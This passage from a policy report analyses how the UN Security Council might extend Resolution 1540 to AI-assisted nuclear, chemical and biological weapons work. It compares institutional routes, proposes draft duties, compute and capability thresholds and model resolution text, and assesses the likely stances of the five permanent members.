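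A new resolution could also imply that Resolution 1540 does not already cover AI-assisted weapons-making. If the Council ordered states to outlaw it, a government could argue that it had been free to permit it since 2004. A veto would be worse, because the same government could then say that the Council had considered the duty and rejected it. A sentence in the new resolution stating that the existing prohibitions apply whatever technology a person uses would largely deal with the first problem. Committee guidance to the same effect, adopted before anyone tables a draft resolution, would help with the second.

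### The cost of a second committee

A separate resolution would avoid reopening the 2004 text to negotiation, but a second committee would compete with the 1540 Committee for the same people. The same fifteen delegations would sit on both, and in many capitals the same few officials would answer both committees' questions. In March 2026 the 1540 Committee had no chair, because Council members were still negotiating who would lead which subsidiary body, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled.

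A new committee would also start without the contacts that the 1540 Committee has built up. By March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report under Resolution 1540 and 157 had named a point of contact. Eight UN members had still not sent the report that the Council requested in 2004. An AI committee would probably face a similar wait for reports, on a subject that changes much faster. It also could not count on easy cooperation with other Council committees, since how closely the 1540 Committee should work with the counter-terrorism committees was disputed in the last review.

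The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026, rejects a new subsidiary body on AI as unrealistic for now because the permanent members lack the consensus it would require. It recommends making better use of the Council's existing tools, such as recurring briefings on AI. Its assessment of a new body covers AI in armed conflict generally, including military targeting, where the major powers have more to lose than from a rule against private bioweapons. Legally, the permanent members also need only refrain from vetoing a resolution. But the advice to adapt existing tools applies fairly strongly here, because the 1540 Committee already works to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

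The best argument for a separate body is that it could recruit AI expertise from the start. Judging whether a government can test an AI model's virology capabilities takes different skills from judging whether it has a sound export licensing system. But the Council could also add a few AI posts to the existing expert group, which would be cheaper, and a new team would gain little independence if it too needed every committee member's approval before acting.

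A separate AI resolution would not need its own committee. The Counter-Terrorism Committee, created to oversee Resolution 1373, now also follows several later resolutions. The Council could adopt a self-contained AI resolution, with its own definitions and an expiry date for the capability controls, and assign it to the 1540 Committee. This would keep AI terms out of the 2004 text and avoid building a second bureaucracy. It would work only with extra posts, since otherwise the same six people would have to handle both resolutions.

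### Starting with a non-binding text

A cautious sponsor might begin with a presidential statement, to get agreed language on AI and weapons of mass destruction that a later resolution could repeat. According to Security Council Report, the Council has so far agreed on only one text devoted to technology, the October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments. Switzerland wrote it, and one member had a reference to peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention removed. In 2021 Estonia drafted a statement on cybersecurity, but dropped it after members disagreed about how to describe international law in cyberspace and some worried about pre-empting the General Assembly.

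Consensus has not become much easier since. When Slovenia wanted a text on AI at the end of 2025, the result was a joint statement with France, Denmark and Greece, which commits only those four countries. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the statement takes no direct position on AI governance. Global Issues reported that talks in September 2026 on a presidential statement about terrorism were tense, partly because of language on new technology.

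The history of non-binding Council texts also suggests that a resolution could take many years to follow. The Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and had adopted six presidential statements on them by 2007, but it didn't adopt a resolution on them until 2013. Similarly, the preamble to Resolution 1540 cites a presidential statement on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction from January 1992, twelve years before the Council imposed any duties. The attacks of September 2001 did more than that statement to make governments want those duties. A preliminary text can supply wording but seems to do little to create urgency, and twelve years is a very long time given the pace of AI development.

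A non-binding text works better when it assigns a task. In December 2022 the Council used a presidential statement to ask the Counter-Terrorism Committee to consider drafting non-binding guiding principles on terrorists' use of new technologies, ThePrint reported. The Council could ask the 1540 Committee to consider drafting similar principles for AI. The Council also has a new informal group of its members' experts on technology, which first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues. The group cannot bind states, but members could use it to identify their disagreements before a formal draft makes their positions harder to change.

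### Matching the route to the aim

Committee guidance is enough for a government that mainly wants would-be attackers prosecuted. The criminal prohibitions already exist, so the Committee would only have to explain that they cover AI-assisted work and that knowingly supplying a model for such work can count as assistance. Guidance could also encourage states to put dangerous AI capabilities on their national control lists. Paragraph 3 would then arguably require those states to control the listed capabilities, without a new Security Council vote. States that didn't list any would have no new obligations, so guidance cannot deal with states with lax controls, which are the reason a universal rule is attractive.

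Controls in every country require a binding resolution. If the mandate covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the 1540 Committee is the better body to oversee it, whether the duties appear in a follow-up to Resolution 1540 or in a separate resolution. This would still be a lot to ask of the Council, which has not used a follow-up to add a substantive duty for states since it adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. Sponsors would do well to keep the AI duties separate from the dispute over the 1540 experts, even if that means leaving the Committee's working methods unchanged.

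A new committee makes sense mainly if the mandate also covers cyberattacks and propaganda, as Morocco's wording suggests, because the 1540 Committee has neither the remit nor the staff for those. A non-binding text suits governments that expect a veto or are not yet persuaded that AI substantially helps attackers. It should set a date for deciding on binding duties, which could be the 2027 review.

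## Drafting the duties and the list of covered AI capabilities

An AI resolution would need more precise wording than Resolution 1540, although vagueness was part of what made that resolution acceptable. When the Council told states in 2004 to guard materials and police borders, customs officers and nuclear regulators already had decades of practice. Governments have no comparable experience of controlling what an AI model can do, so many would not know how to carry out a vague instruction.

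### Why "appropriate effective" won agreement

The phrase "appropriate effective" occurs five times in paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540, once for the criminal laws and once for each type of domestic control. This wording helped sponsors answer the charge that the Council's fifteen members were writing laws for everyone else. At the open debate six days before the vote, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Brazil asked for wording that respected the independence of national congresses. France said the Council was setting goals and leaving each state free to define its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. Spain considered the draft non-intrusive for much the same reason.

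Pakistan was the Council member the sponsors most needed to persuade. At the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's ambassador repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", then explained that the sponsors had promised not to prescribe specific legislation and had made this explicit in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540. The United States told members that each state would meet the requirements in the way that best suited its legal system. The flexible wording was only one reason for the unanimous vote, because the sponsors also made other concessions, such as adding references to disarmament.

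Ahlström points out in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that the text has no criteria for judging what is appropriate or effective, and that the Council published no drafting history to help interpret it. This vagueness caused problems within two years. By April 2006, some governments had told the 1540 Committee that their export control laws satisfied the duty to criminalise weapons work. Others cited laws that applied only to terrorists, or measures they had taken under treaties that mostly concern states. The Committee had to explain that none of this was enough.

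According to Ahlström, only 38 of the 129 states that had reported by then controlled intangible transfers of technology, such as sending a design by email. This gap is directly relevant to AI. Lack of money and staff explains some of it, but the resolution's binding paragraphs also never mention intangible transfers, so a government that controlled only physical shipments could believe it had complied.

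New York had a similar problem with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed a rewritten version three months later, but the Security Council can't count on repairing a text that quickly. The sensible compromise is to keep "appropriate effective" as the standard for each state's choice of statutes, agencies and penalties, and to specify the minimum result every national system must achieve.

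### What national laws already require

The Council could borrow from rules in several jurisdictions. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to fine them from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice shows developers of the most capable models how to comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

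New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its register of large developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). China relies on separate measures instead of one AI statute. Its main rules for chatbots, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, cover services offered to the public and require some providers to pass a security assessment.

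AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the American state laws by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, so mandatory transparency is the right starting point. This is a good reason to keep technical standards out of a Council resolution, but a weaker reason to require only transparency, because a published safety plan does little to stop a thief from copying a model.

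### Building the duties

The criminal clause is the simplest, since it would mainly confirm that paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already covers knowingly supplying an AI model, or help in using one, for weapons work. "Knowingly" needs a narrow definition, because every developer would risk prosecution if it were enough to know that a stranger might misuse a model. A better test is in a United States statute on explosives and weapons of mass destruction, which makes it a crime to teach someone to make such a weapon while knowing that this person intends to use the teaching for a violent federal crime. Under that test, the clause would cover someone who removes a model's safeguards for a customer they know is planning an attack, but not a company whose customer deceived it.

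A duty to test models before release has more precedents, but it can easily be written so that a bad result has no consequences. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment before it deploys a new frontier model. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the risks to assess include expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Neither law prohibits release after a bad result, though New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The EU's act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to reduce the risks they find as well as assess them. The Council should follow the EU and require that developers reduce the risks their tests find.

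There is some international support for this. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), endorsed by organisations from the United States, China, Russia and India, asks governments to make high-priority safety tests routine and to consider what should follow when a test finds a dangerous capability. INHR, a non-profit that runs unofficial talks between experts from these countries, also warns testers not to confirm a danger by creating it in a laboratory, and recommends safe proxy experiments instead. It wants tests to cover models together with the robots and software around them, since a model that fails alone may succeed with tools. The endorsers are universities, think tanks and companies, so their support is weak evidence of how their governments would vote.

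Restrictions should apply only to a model's dangerous capabilities. A general chatbot might be able to help design a pathogen if it had no safeguards, but nearly all of its users want help with things like homework or spreadsheets. Requiring all of them to prove who they are would be disproportionate. The developer could instead block the dangerous help for ordinary users and allow it only for people whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as vaccine researchers.

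Securing a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, corresponds to the duties in paragraph 3 to account for and physically protect materials. Accounting for a file means recording what copies exist and who can open them. The RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. A Council clause could state the aim of keeping weights from anyone without authorisation and leave the technical standard to governments.

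Specialised biological design tools, which predict or propose proteins, genomes or molecules, are the largest gap in current law. Most of them cannot hold a conversation, so laws on general-purpose AI tend not to cover them. INHR suggests that governments consider limiting open access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, goes further and calls for significant restrictions on both the use and the weights of any system shown to be dangerous in this way. Checking users would be less of a burden than with chatbots, because these tools have far fewer users, most of whom work at institutions that can vouch for them.

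Screening synthetic DNA is different because it regulates a physical product. A company that makes DNA to order compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. This stops some attackers whichever AI model they used, if any, and would arguably fit in Resolution 1540 without any mention of AI. INHR would extend the checks to makers of desktop machines that print DNA, since someone who has one doesn't need to order DNA from a company.

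Rules on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids remain patchy. The US framework of 2024 was a condition of federal research funding, so it never bound private buyers. In May 2025 a presidential order told officials to replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025. A Council mandate would add the most on screening, because a customer refused in one country can order from another.

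The RAISE Act sets a better deadline for incident reporting than California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. But its trigger is wrong for a non-proliferation rule, because the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A non-proliferation rule has to apply as soon as the weights are stolen, when there is still some chance of finding the copies. The EU's code comes closer to this, with a five-day limit for reporting serious security breaches, including the theft of weights.

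The duty to cooperate across borders needs the most cautious drafting. Early drafts of Resolution 1540 asked states to "interdict" suspicious shipments if necessary. According to Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, China was the last permanent member to agree and did so only after that word was removed. The equivalent for AI would be permission to disable servers in another country, and a draft that hinted at it would probably meet the same resistance. The binding duties can be limited to naming a contact point, as INHR also recommends, and warning any government that a stolen model seems to threaten. Joint investigations can stay under the non-binding "calls upon".

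States would also have to control exports of covered models. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) notes that growth in biotechnology has already increased the volume of transfers subject to export controls, especially of software and technology, so licensing officials have some experience with intangible goods. Export controls on model weights themselves have a poor record. The United States introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the largest closed models in January 2025 and announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

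### Three ways to define what is covered

Governments could identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do in tests, or by their type.

Compute is the easiest to measure, and a developer knows roughly how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run will take before it starts. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. The American laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold is a sensible way to avoid burdening start-ups, but a small laboratory's model is just as useful to an attacker.

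A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP at first and the compute it needs falls threefold a year. After *t* years it takes 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* FLOP. It reaches 10^25 FLOP when 3^*t* = 10, which gives *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. After about 4.2 years it needs 10^24 FLOP.

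Threefold is a reasonable figure. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute required for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Its range was five to fourteen months, so the tenfold drop could take as little as 1.4 years or as much as 3.9. The estimate is based on models trained up to 2023, and nobody has shown that the compute required for skill in virology falls at the same rate as for general language ability. But even the slowest rate in the range would make a 10^26 threshold obsolete within a few years of a vote. To track one capability, the threshold would have to fall by about two-thirds every year, and it would cover more and more harmless models as it fell.

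Biological models are often below the compute thresholds from the start. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the product of those two numbers, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about one forty-fifth of the American threshold and less than a quarter of the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

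Even 10^23 would miss some tools. Chaudhry and Klein describe how a toxicology company used its drug-discovery software to propose 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They call these toxins that the software "was able to find", which is too strong, because they were predictions and most of the compounds were new. But the amount of computing is striking. At a generous trillion operations a second, six hours comes to about 2 × 10^16 operations, billions of times less than 10^26. (This counts running the software and leaves out training it, which is unlikely to have come anywhere near the legal thresholds.)

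Testing measures uplift, which is what matters, but it happens after training, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them. Few governments have the staff to run tests, and a government that doesn't test won't find any covered models. Most states would therefore need to rely on results from the developer's home country or a foreign institute.

The baseline for uplift also poses a problem. If it includes what someone could do with other AI models, a single dangerous open release would raise it and free every later model of equal ability from control. If it excludes other models, states may go on restricting models that no longer give anyone an advantage. Excluding them is safer so long as the controls expire unless the Council renews them, because one careless publisher could not then in effect end the controls for everyone.

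A list of model types would suit Resolution 1540 best, because the resolution already defines related materials by reference to lists and export officials know how to use them. But the Council has never endorsed a control list under Resolution 1540, as the WTO notes, and each state picks its own. A list of AI models would also become outdated quickly, and its categories are hard to define. INHR's definition of a biological AI model includes any model trained on biological data, including epidemiological data, for tasks in the life sciences, so it would cover a program that forecasts flu admissions. INHR avoids this problem by reserving its stricter proposals for models with "capabilities of concern", but identifying those models would still require testing.

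The three definitions give quite different results for the same models:

| Model | Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Tested capability | List of biological and chemical model types |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, gives expert-level weapons help | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Equally capable model trained about two years later with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Genome model, 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Missed | Depends on the result | Covered |
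| Toxin-design software on an old desktop computer | Missed | Covered if someone tests it and finds substantial uplift | Covered |
| Flu forecasting model | Missed | Not covered | Covered if the list is broad |

Compute thresholds and lists of model types are better used to decide which models to test than which to restrict. Developers would have to test any model that exceeds the threshold or is of a listed type, and controls would apply only if the results were bad. An error in the threshold or the list would then lead to an unnecessary test or a missed model, and a yearly review could correct either. Evo 2 shows why controls should depend on test results. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, which reduces the danger but doesn't change the model's type or where it falls on the compute scale.

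### Four hard cases

Open-weight releases are the hardest to fit into duties modelled on physical security, because publication makes the weights available to everyone. The RAISE Act's security provision covers only unreleased weights, so it doesn't constrain a developer that chooses to publish. The EU exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Banning all large open releases would be simple but would take useful models from researchers and from countries that can't afford to train their own. A narrower rule would forbid publication only when a model has a covered capability.

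The test then has to cover how others could modify the model after its release. Chaudhry and Klein argue that developers who plan to publish weights should check whether fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) could introduce the danger. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may stop refusing after an afternoon of fine-tuning. A mandate could not control models already in circulation. Pakistan welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble to Resolution 1540 as proof that the duties were not retroactive, and an AI text would need the same assurance.

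On the other hand, the rule could be too burdensome for a university building a biology model. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that New York exempts accredited universities in the state. The EU's act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and China's interim measures exempt research that never reaches the public. Copying these exemptions would be a mistake, since universities build many of the specialised tools and often publish them. A better exemption would depend on the activity. Researchers could build and study a model inside their institution without a permit if they keep it secure, but they would have to test it before sharing the weights. A national institute could run the test free of charge, so that small laboratories do not abandon good projects because of the requirement.

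A state's own military programme falls outside the mandate, as it did in 2004. Pakistan said then that it would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities or strategic assets, and other nuclear powers would be little more willing to answer questions about their AI. The RAISE Act likewise excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's act does not apply to military systems. But a model stolen from a defence laboratory is as dangerous as one stolen from a company, so the exclusion should cover testing, access and reporting but not the duty to secure weights. Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 is a precedent, because its controls on materials apply regardless of who holds them.

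A private AI company could count as a non-state actor, because the 2004 definition depends on whether a state has lawfully authorised the activity. Ahlström reads the definition as covering the network that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran to sell nuclear technology. Datan is less sure, because Khan's links to the Pakistani state made it unclear who had authorised what. AI would make this ambiguity worse, because many leading developers have government contracts and a licensing system would give others an official permit. A company that helped a militia with a pathogen could claim that its licence was lawful authority. The text should specify that permission to develop, sell or publish a model never counts as lawful authority to help make a weapon.

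The same definition should not turn ordinary support for industry into a breach. Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 forbids support for non-state actors that "attempt" to obtain the weapons, so a government may subsidise an AI company whose product a criminal later misuses. Officials would violate the paragraph if they kept paying the company after learning that it was itself doing weapons work.

### Model text written for this report

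No government or UN body has proposed the following wording. It assumes a separate resolution that the 1540 Committee would oversee.

*The Security Council,*

*Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter of the United Nations,*

1. *Affirms* that paragraphs 1 and 2 of resolution 1540 (2004) apply whatever technology a non-State actor uses;

2. *Decides* that every State shall make it a crime, under appropriate effective laws that it enforces, for any person to provide a non-State actor with an AI model, access to one or help in using one, knowing that the recipient intends to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;

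3. *Decides* that all States shall take appropriate effective measures which, at a minimum, require developers under their jurisdiction to:

   (a) test any model described in the annex for covered capabilities before releasing it or transferring its weights;

   (b) withhold from publication the weights of any model with a covered capability, and open that capability only to users whose identity and legitimate purpose they have checked;

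   (c) secure those weights against theft and keep a record of copies;

   (d) report any theft of those weights, or any attempt to use the model for such weapons, to a national authority within 72 hours, whether or not anyone has suffered harm;

4. *Decides* that all States shall require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers, and suppliers of equipment for making them to check buyers;

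5. *Decides* that all States shall control exports of models with covered capabilities, including electronic transfers, name a contact point and promptly warn any State that a reported theft may endanger; and *calls upon* all States to cooperate in investigations, consistent with international law;

6. *Decides* that paragraph 3 does not apply to a State's own military activities, except for subparagraph (c), and that permission to develop, sell or publish a model is not lawful authority to assist in making such weapons;

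7. *Decides* that nothing in this resolution authorises force or interference with computers in another State, alters rights or duties under the treaties named in paragraph 5 of resolution 1540 (2004), or applies to weights that a developer published before its adoption;

8. *Decides* that paragraph 3 and the export controls in paragraph 5 shall expire after three years unless the Council renews them, and that the 1540 Committee shall review the annex every year.

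"Covered capability" means the ability of an AI model, including after changes that a recipient could readily make, to substantially increase a non-State actor's capacity to make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons beyond what the actor could do without AI.

*Annex.* Developers must test any model that (i) was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, (ii) was trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 FLOP, or (iii) can design toxic chemicals, toxins or pathogens, whatever its training compute.

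## Whether the five permanent members would agree

All five permanent members could plausibly allow a short resolution confirming that Resolution 1540's prohibitions apply to weapons work done with AI. They would be much less likely to allow controls on AI developers. The United States rejects international control of AI, Russia doubts that the subject belongs in the Council, and none of the five has publicly asked for a mandate of this kind.

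### Votes, vetoes and abstentions

A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which read literally means that all five must vote yes. But the Council has let resolutions pass despite abstentions since its early years, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. The resolution still binds a permanent member that abstained.

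If all five permanent members vote in favour, a sponsor needs the votes of only four of the ten elected members. Each abstention by a permanent member raises that number by one, so the sponsor would need six if the United States and Russia abstained, and seven if China also abstained. A sponsor could realistically find seven.

Adoption would achieve less for an AI resolution than it did for Resolution 1540, though, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers. If either government abstained and then declined to regulate its companies, it would be in breach of the resolution but could veto any attempt by the Council to respond. The resolution could pass without their active support, but its controls on developers would do little unless they cooperated afterwards.

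### How the five agreed in 2004

In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Security Council to have every state criminalise proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within its borders. Paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540 include all three measures. The United States then negotiated privately with the other four permanent members for about six months, and showed the agreed draft to the elected members on 24 March 2004. The five published no record of these talks, so outsiders know about them from early drafts and diplomats' later accounts.

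The United States also wanted help stopping ships. In December 2002 Spanish forces had boarded the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and the United States let it sail on because it found no legal ground for seizing the cargo. The following May, Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members agree to stop suspect shipments using powers they already have. A Council resolution requiring states to "interdict" such shipments would have given the initiative the UN's backing.

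Datan records that China, which had not joined the Proliferation Security Initiative and doubted its legality, opposed the draft of Resolution 1540 until the reference to interdiction was removed. Only the request for cooperative action in paragraph 10 remained. China voted for the resolution but, unlike the other four permanent members, did not co-sponsor it.

It is harder to establish which words were removed at Russia's request. Russia had not joined the initiative during the talks either (it joined about a month after the vote), so it probably welcomed the same deletion. It was satisfied enough with the draft to co-sponsor it.

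The exposure of A. Q. Khan's network also helped, because it was a current example of private dealers doing what the draft would prohibit. On 4 February 2004, while the five were still negotiating, Khan confessed on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear technology. A week later Bush urged the Council to adopt his proposal quickly.

The resolution also required very little of the permanent members. None had to give up or disclose a weapon, because the duties concern only non-state actors. All five already had export controls and laws on dangerous materials, so most of the new work fell to governments without them. Each would have a permanent seat on the committee reading the reports. None of the five had reason to use its veto to protect terrorists. Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya, and China feared militants in Xinjiang.

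An AI resolution limited to criminal prohibitions would, much like Resolution 1540, leave most of the new work to states other than the permanent members. Controls on developers would shift much of that work to the permanent members, because most other states have few developers to regulate. A duty to test models before release would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies, which their governments are keen to promote. A duty to withhold some model weights from publication would be especially awkward for China, since Alibaba and DeepSeek have built much of their international following on open-weight models. France has a similar but smaller interest because of Mistral.

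### The United States

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He hoped the UN would play a constructive role. But the next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

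These positions can be reconciled. Trump proposed using AI to police the convention, which restricts what governments do, while Kratsios objected to international rules on AI itself. A White House could want the first and veto the second. Trump's proposal was still striking, because the convention has never had an inspectorate and the United States walked away from talks on a verification protocol in 2001. A sponsor could cite the president's public statement that biological weapons call for international action in which AI has a part.

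A sponsor could also argue that a mandate modelled on Resolution 1540 is not centralised control, because each government would write and enforce its own laws. Kratsios said that progress depends on "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to the United Nations transcript, and national laws would preserve both better than a world AI agency would. This is a good argument for the criminal prohibitions but a much weaker one for the developer controls, because Kratsios attacked broad regulation itself, saying that it stifles innovation and encourages centralisation. He also described "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation.

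The United States also has a commercial reason to resist. Kratsios promoted a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology to allies and partners. The administration may be willing to restrict exports to particular rivals, but a standing Council duty to control exports of certain models would leave it less free to run its own programme as it chose. In September 2026 Kratsios was still rejecting a "new global governance structure", so a year of rapid progress in AI had not softened the position much. On present evidence, the United States would be more likely to veto a text with binding developer controls than to abstain.

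### Russia

In its September 2025 statement, Russia questioned how AI as a "generic topic" fits the Council's mandate. Its representative also said that moving discussion of AI's effects on "non-proliferation and disarmament" into the Council was "at the very least premature". This second objection covers the link between AI and weapons of mass destruction, so a sponsor can't assume that Russia would stop objecting if the subject narrowed from AI in general to weapons.

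Russia objected in part that Western states are overrepresented among the Council's fifteen members and might use it to protect their technological lead. It also rejected attempts to divide AI applications into good and bad, and asked who would decide which uses are responsible. A list of covered capabilities would raise the same question, particularly if most of the test results came from British and American institutes.

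Other parts of the statement are more promising. Russia supported a coordinating role for the UN, wanted states to lead in making universal agreements, and called for AI developers to comply with national laws. It also co-sponsored Resolution 1540 and voted to renew the 1540 Committee's mandate in 2022. Russia would probably find it easier to accept a text presented as routine upkeep of Resolution 1540 than one announced as the Council's first AI law. Even then, it would be more likely to abstain than to vote in favour.

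### China

Of the five, China has come closest to endorsing the subject of the mandate. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, told the Council in 2025 that it had an "indispensable" role in advancing AI governance and managing non-traditional security risks. He asked it to give due regard to the misuse of AI by terrorist groups, extremist forces and transnational criminal networks, which are much the same groups that Resolution 1540 targeted, and to promote a joint international response.

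But Ma also opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", along with decoupling, severing supply chains and artificial barriers to technology. Beijing uses this language to criticise American restrictions on advanced chip sales. It would probably see a duty to control exports of AI models the same way, and ask for a paragraph protecting peaceful use and technology transfer. If that paragraph were broad enough, any government could cite it as a reason not to control a transfer.

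China's record on cybersecurity is another reason not to assume it would agree. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called the issue "highly specialized and technical" and preferred to discuss it elsewhere, according to Security Council Report. Computing thresholds and tests of a model's virology skills are at least as technical. China may want the Council to condemn terrorists' use of AI but not to decide which models are dangerous.

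### Britain and France

Britain has argued most explicitly that the threat exists. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, warned in the 2025 debate of "ultra novel chemical and biological weapons" and said that terrorists, like everyone else, now carry superhuman expertise in their smartphones. He called for resilience, supported by Britain's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report. He did not ask for a resolution, and by September 2026 Britain was looking to the G20 for common standards.

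France told the same debate that the Council has a specific role on AI, provided it adds value within its mandate and works in step with other UN processes. Its examples were conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding. The statement discussed autonomous weapons at some length but did not mention terrorists acquiring chemical or biological weapons. France later joined Slovenia's statement on AI, which urged Council members to work together to anticipate, assess and address emerging risks.

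Neither government is likely to veto an AI mandate, but neither has proposed one. Resolution 1540 had the backing of a permanent member, whose president raised it in two major speeches and whose diplomats spent half a year negotiating with the other four. Morocco's suggestion has no comparable sponsor. An elected member could sponsor it, but would serve only a two-year term and have less to offer the United States, Russia and China in return for their votes.

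### What they have accepted so far

The presidential statement of 21 October 2024, which promised more systematic attention to scientific developments, shows how much all fifteen members would agree to. Almost everything the negotiators cut from earlier drafts would have given somebody a task. According to Security Council Report, they removed language encouraging the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports on the crises before the Council, along with references to expert advice and partnerships with scientists. They also dropped the idea that the Council should "anticipate" scientific developments as well as take them into account.

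Elected members may have asked for some of the cuts, so the permanent members may not be responsible for all of them. Security Council Report does not name the member that had the reference to peace operations removed. Russia said at the meeting that the Council "should not encroach" on the work of the General Assembly's peacekeeping committee, which suggests but does not prove that it was Russia. The 2024 statement is best read as a minimum, because a resolution could go further if the reluctant members abstained.

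The five permanent members find it easier to agree on technology when the subject is terrorism. On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, the Council adopted a presidential statement expressing deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), the Council singled out the internet and drones, recognised that innovation can also help to counter terrorism, and stressed that states need to cooperate. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025) records that the Council had also adopted a presidential statement on terrorism the year before.

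It is less clear whether the 2026 statement names AI. Xinhua's account does not mention it. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a passage calling for an effective system to counter terrorists' use of several technologies, including AI, but attributes it to a "press statement", which is a less formal kind of Council text. The quotation may come from a separate document or from remarks to reporters. Neither account mentions weapons of mass destruction or any new duty for states. A month before the statement, a UN official presenting a report on Islamic State told Council members that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI, according to a United Nations meeting summary.

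On 7 December 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 2840, on protecting medical care in war, by 13 votes to none, with Russia and the United States abstaining. The resolution calls on all parties to ensure that new technologies, "including artificial intelligence-enabled and autonomous systems", do not undermine that protection (Xinhua, *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care*, 2026). It also affirms the need for control and human judgment over lethal autonomous weapons. Denmark, the sponsor, said it was the first resolution to address the effects of modern warfare on healthcare, from digital attacks to AI-enabled systems.

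The two abstaining members, the United States and Russia, are also the two most sceptical of the Council's role in AI, but the reasons they gave don't suggest that they abstained because of AI. Neither is reported to have mentioned it. According to the Associated Press report *UN condemns attacks on hospitals during conflicts and demands a halt* (AsiaOne, 2026), the American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said that the resolution "misstates the law in several important aspects". Her Russian counterpart, Maria Zabolotskaya, said that several provisions "fail to reflect international law" and complained that Denmark supplies weapons to Ukraine.

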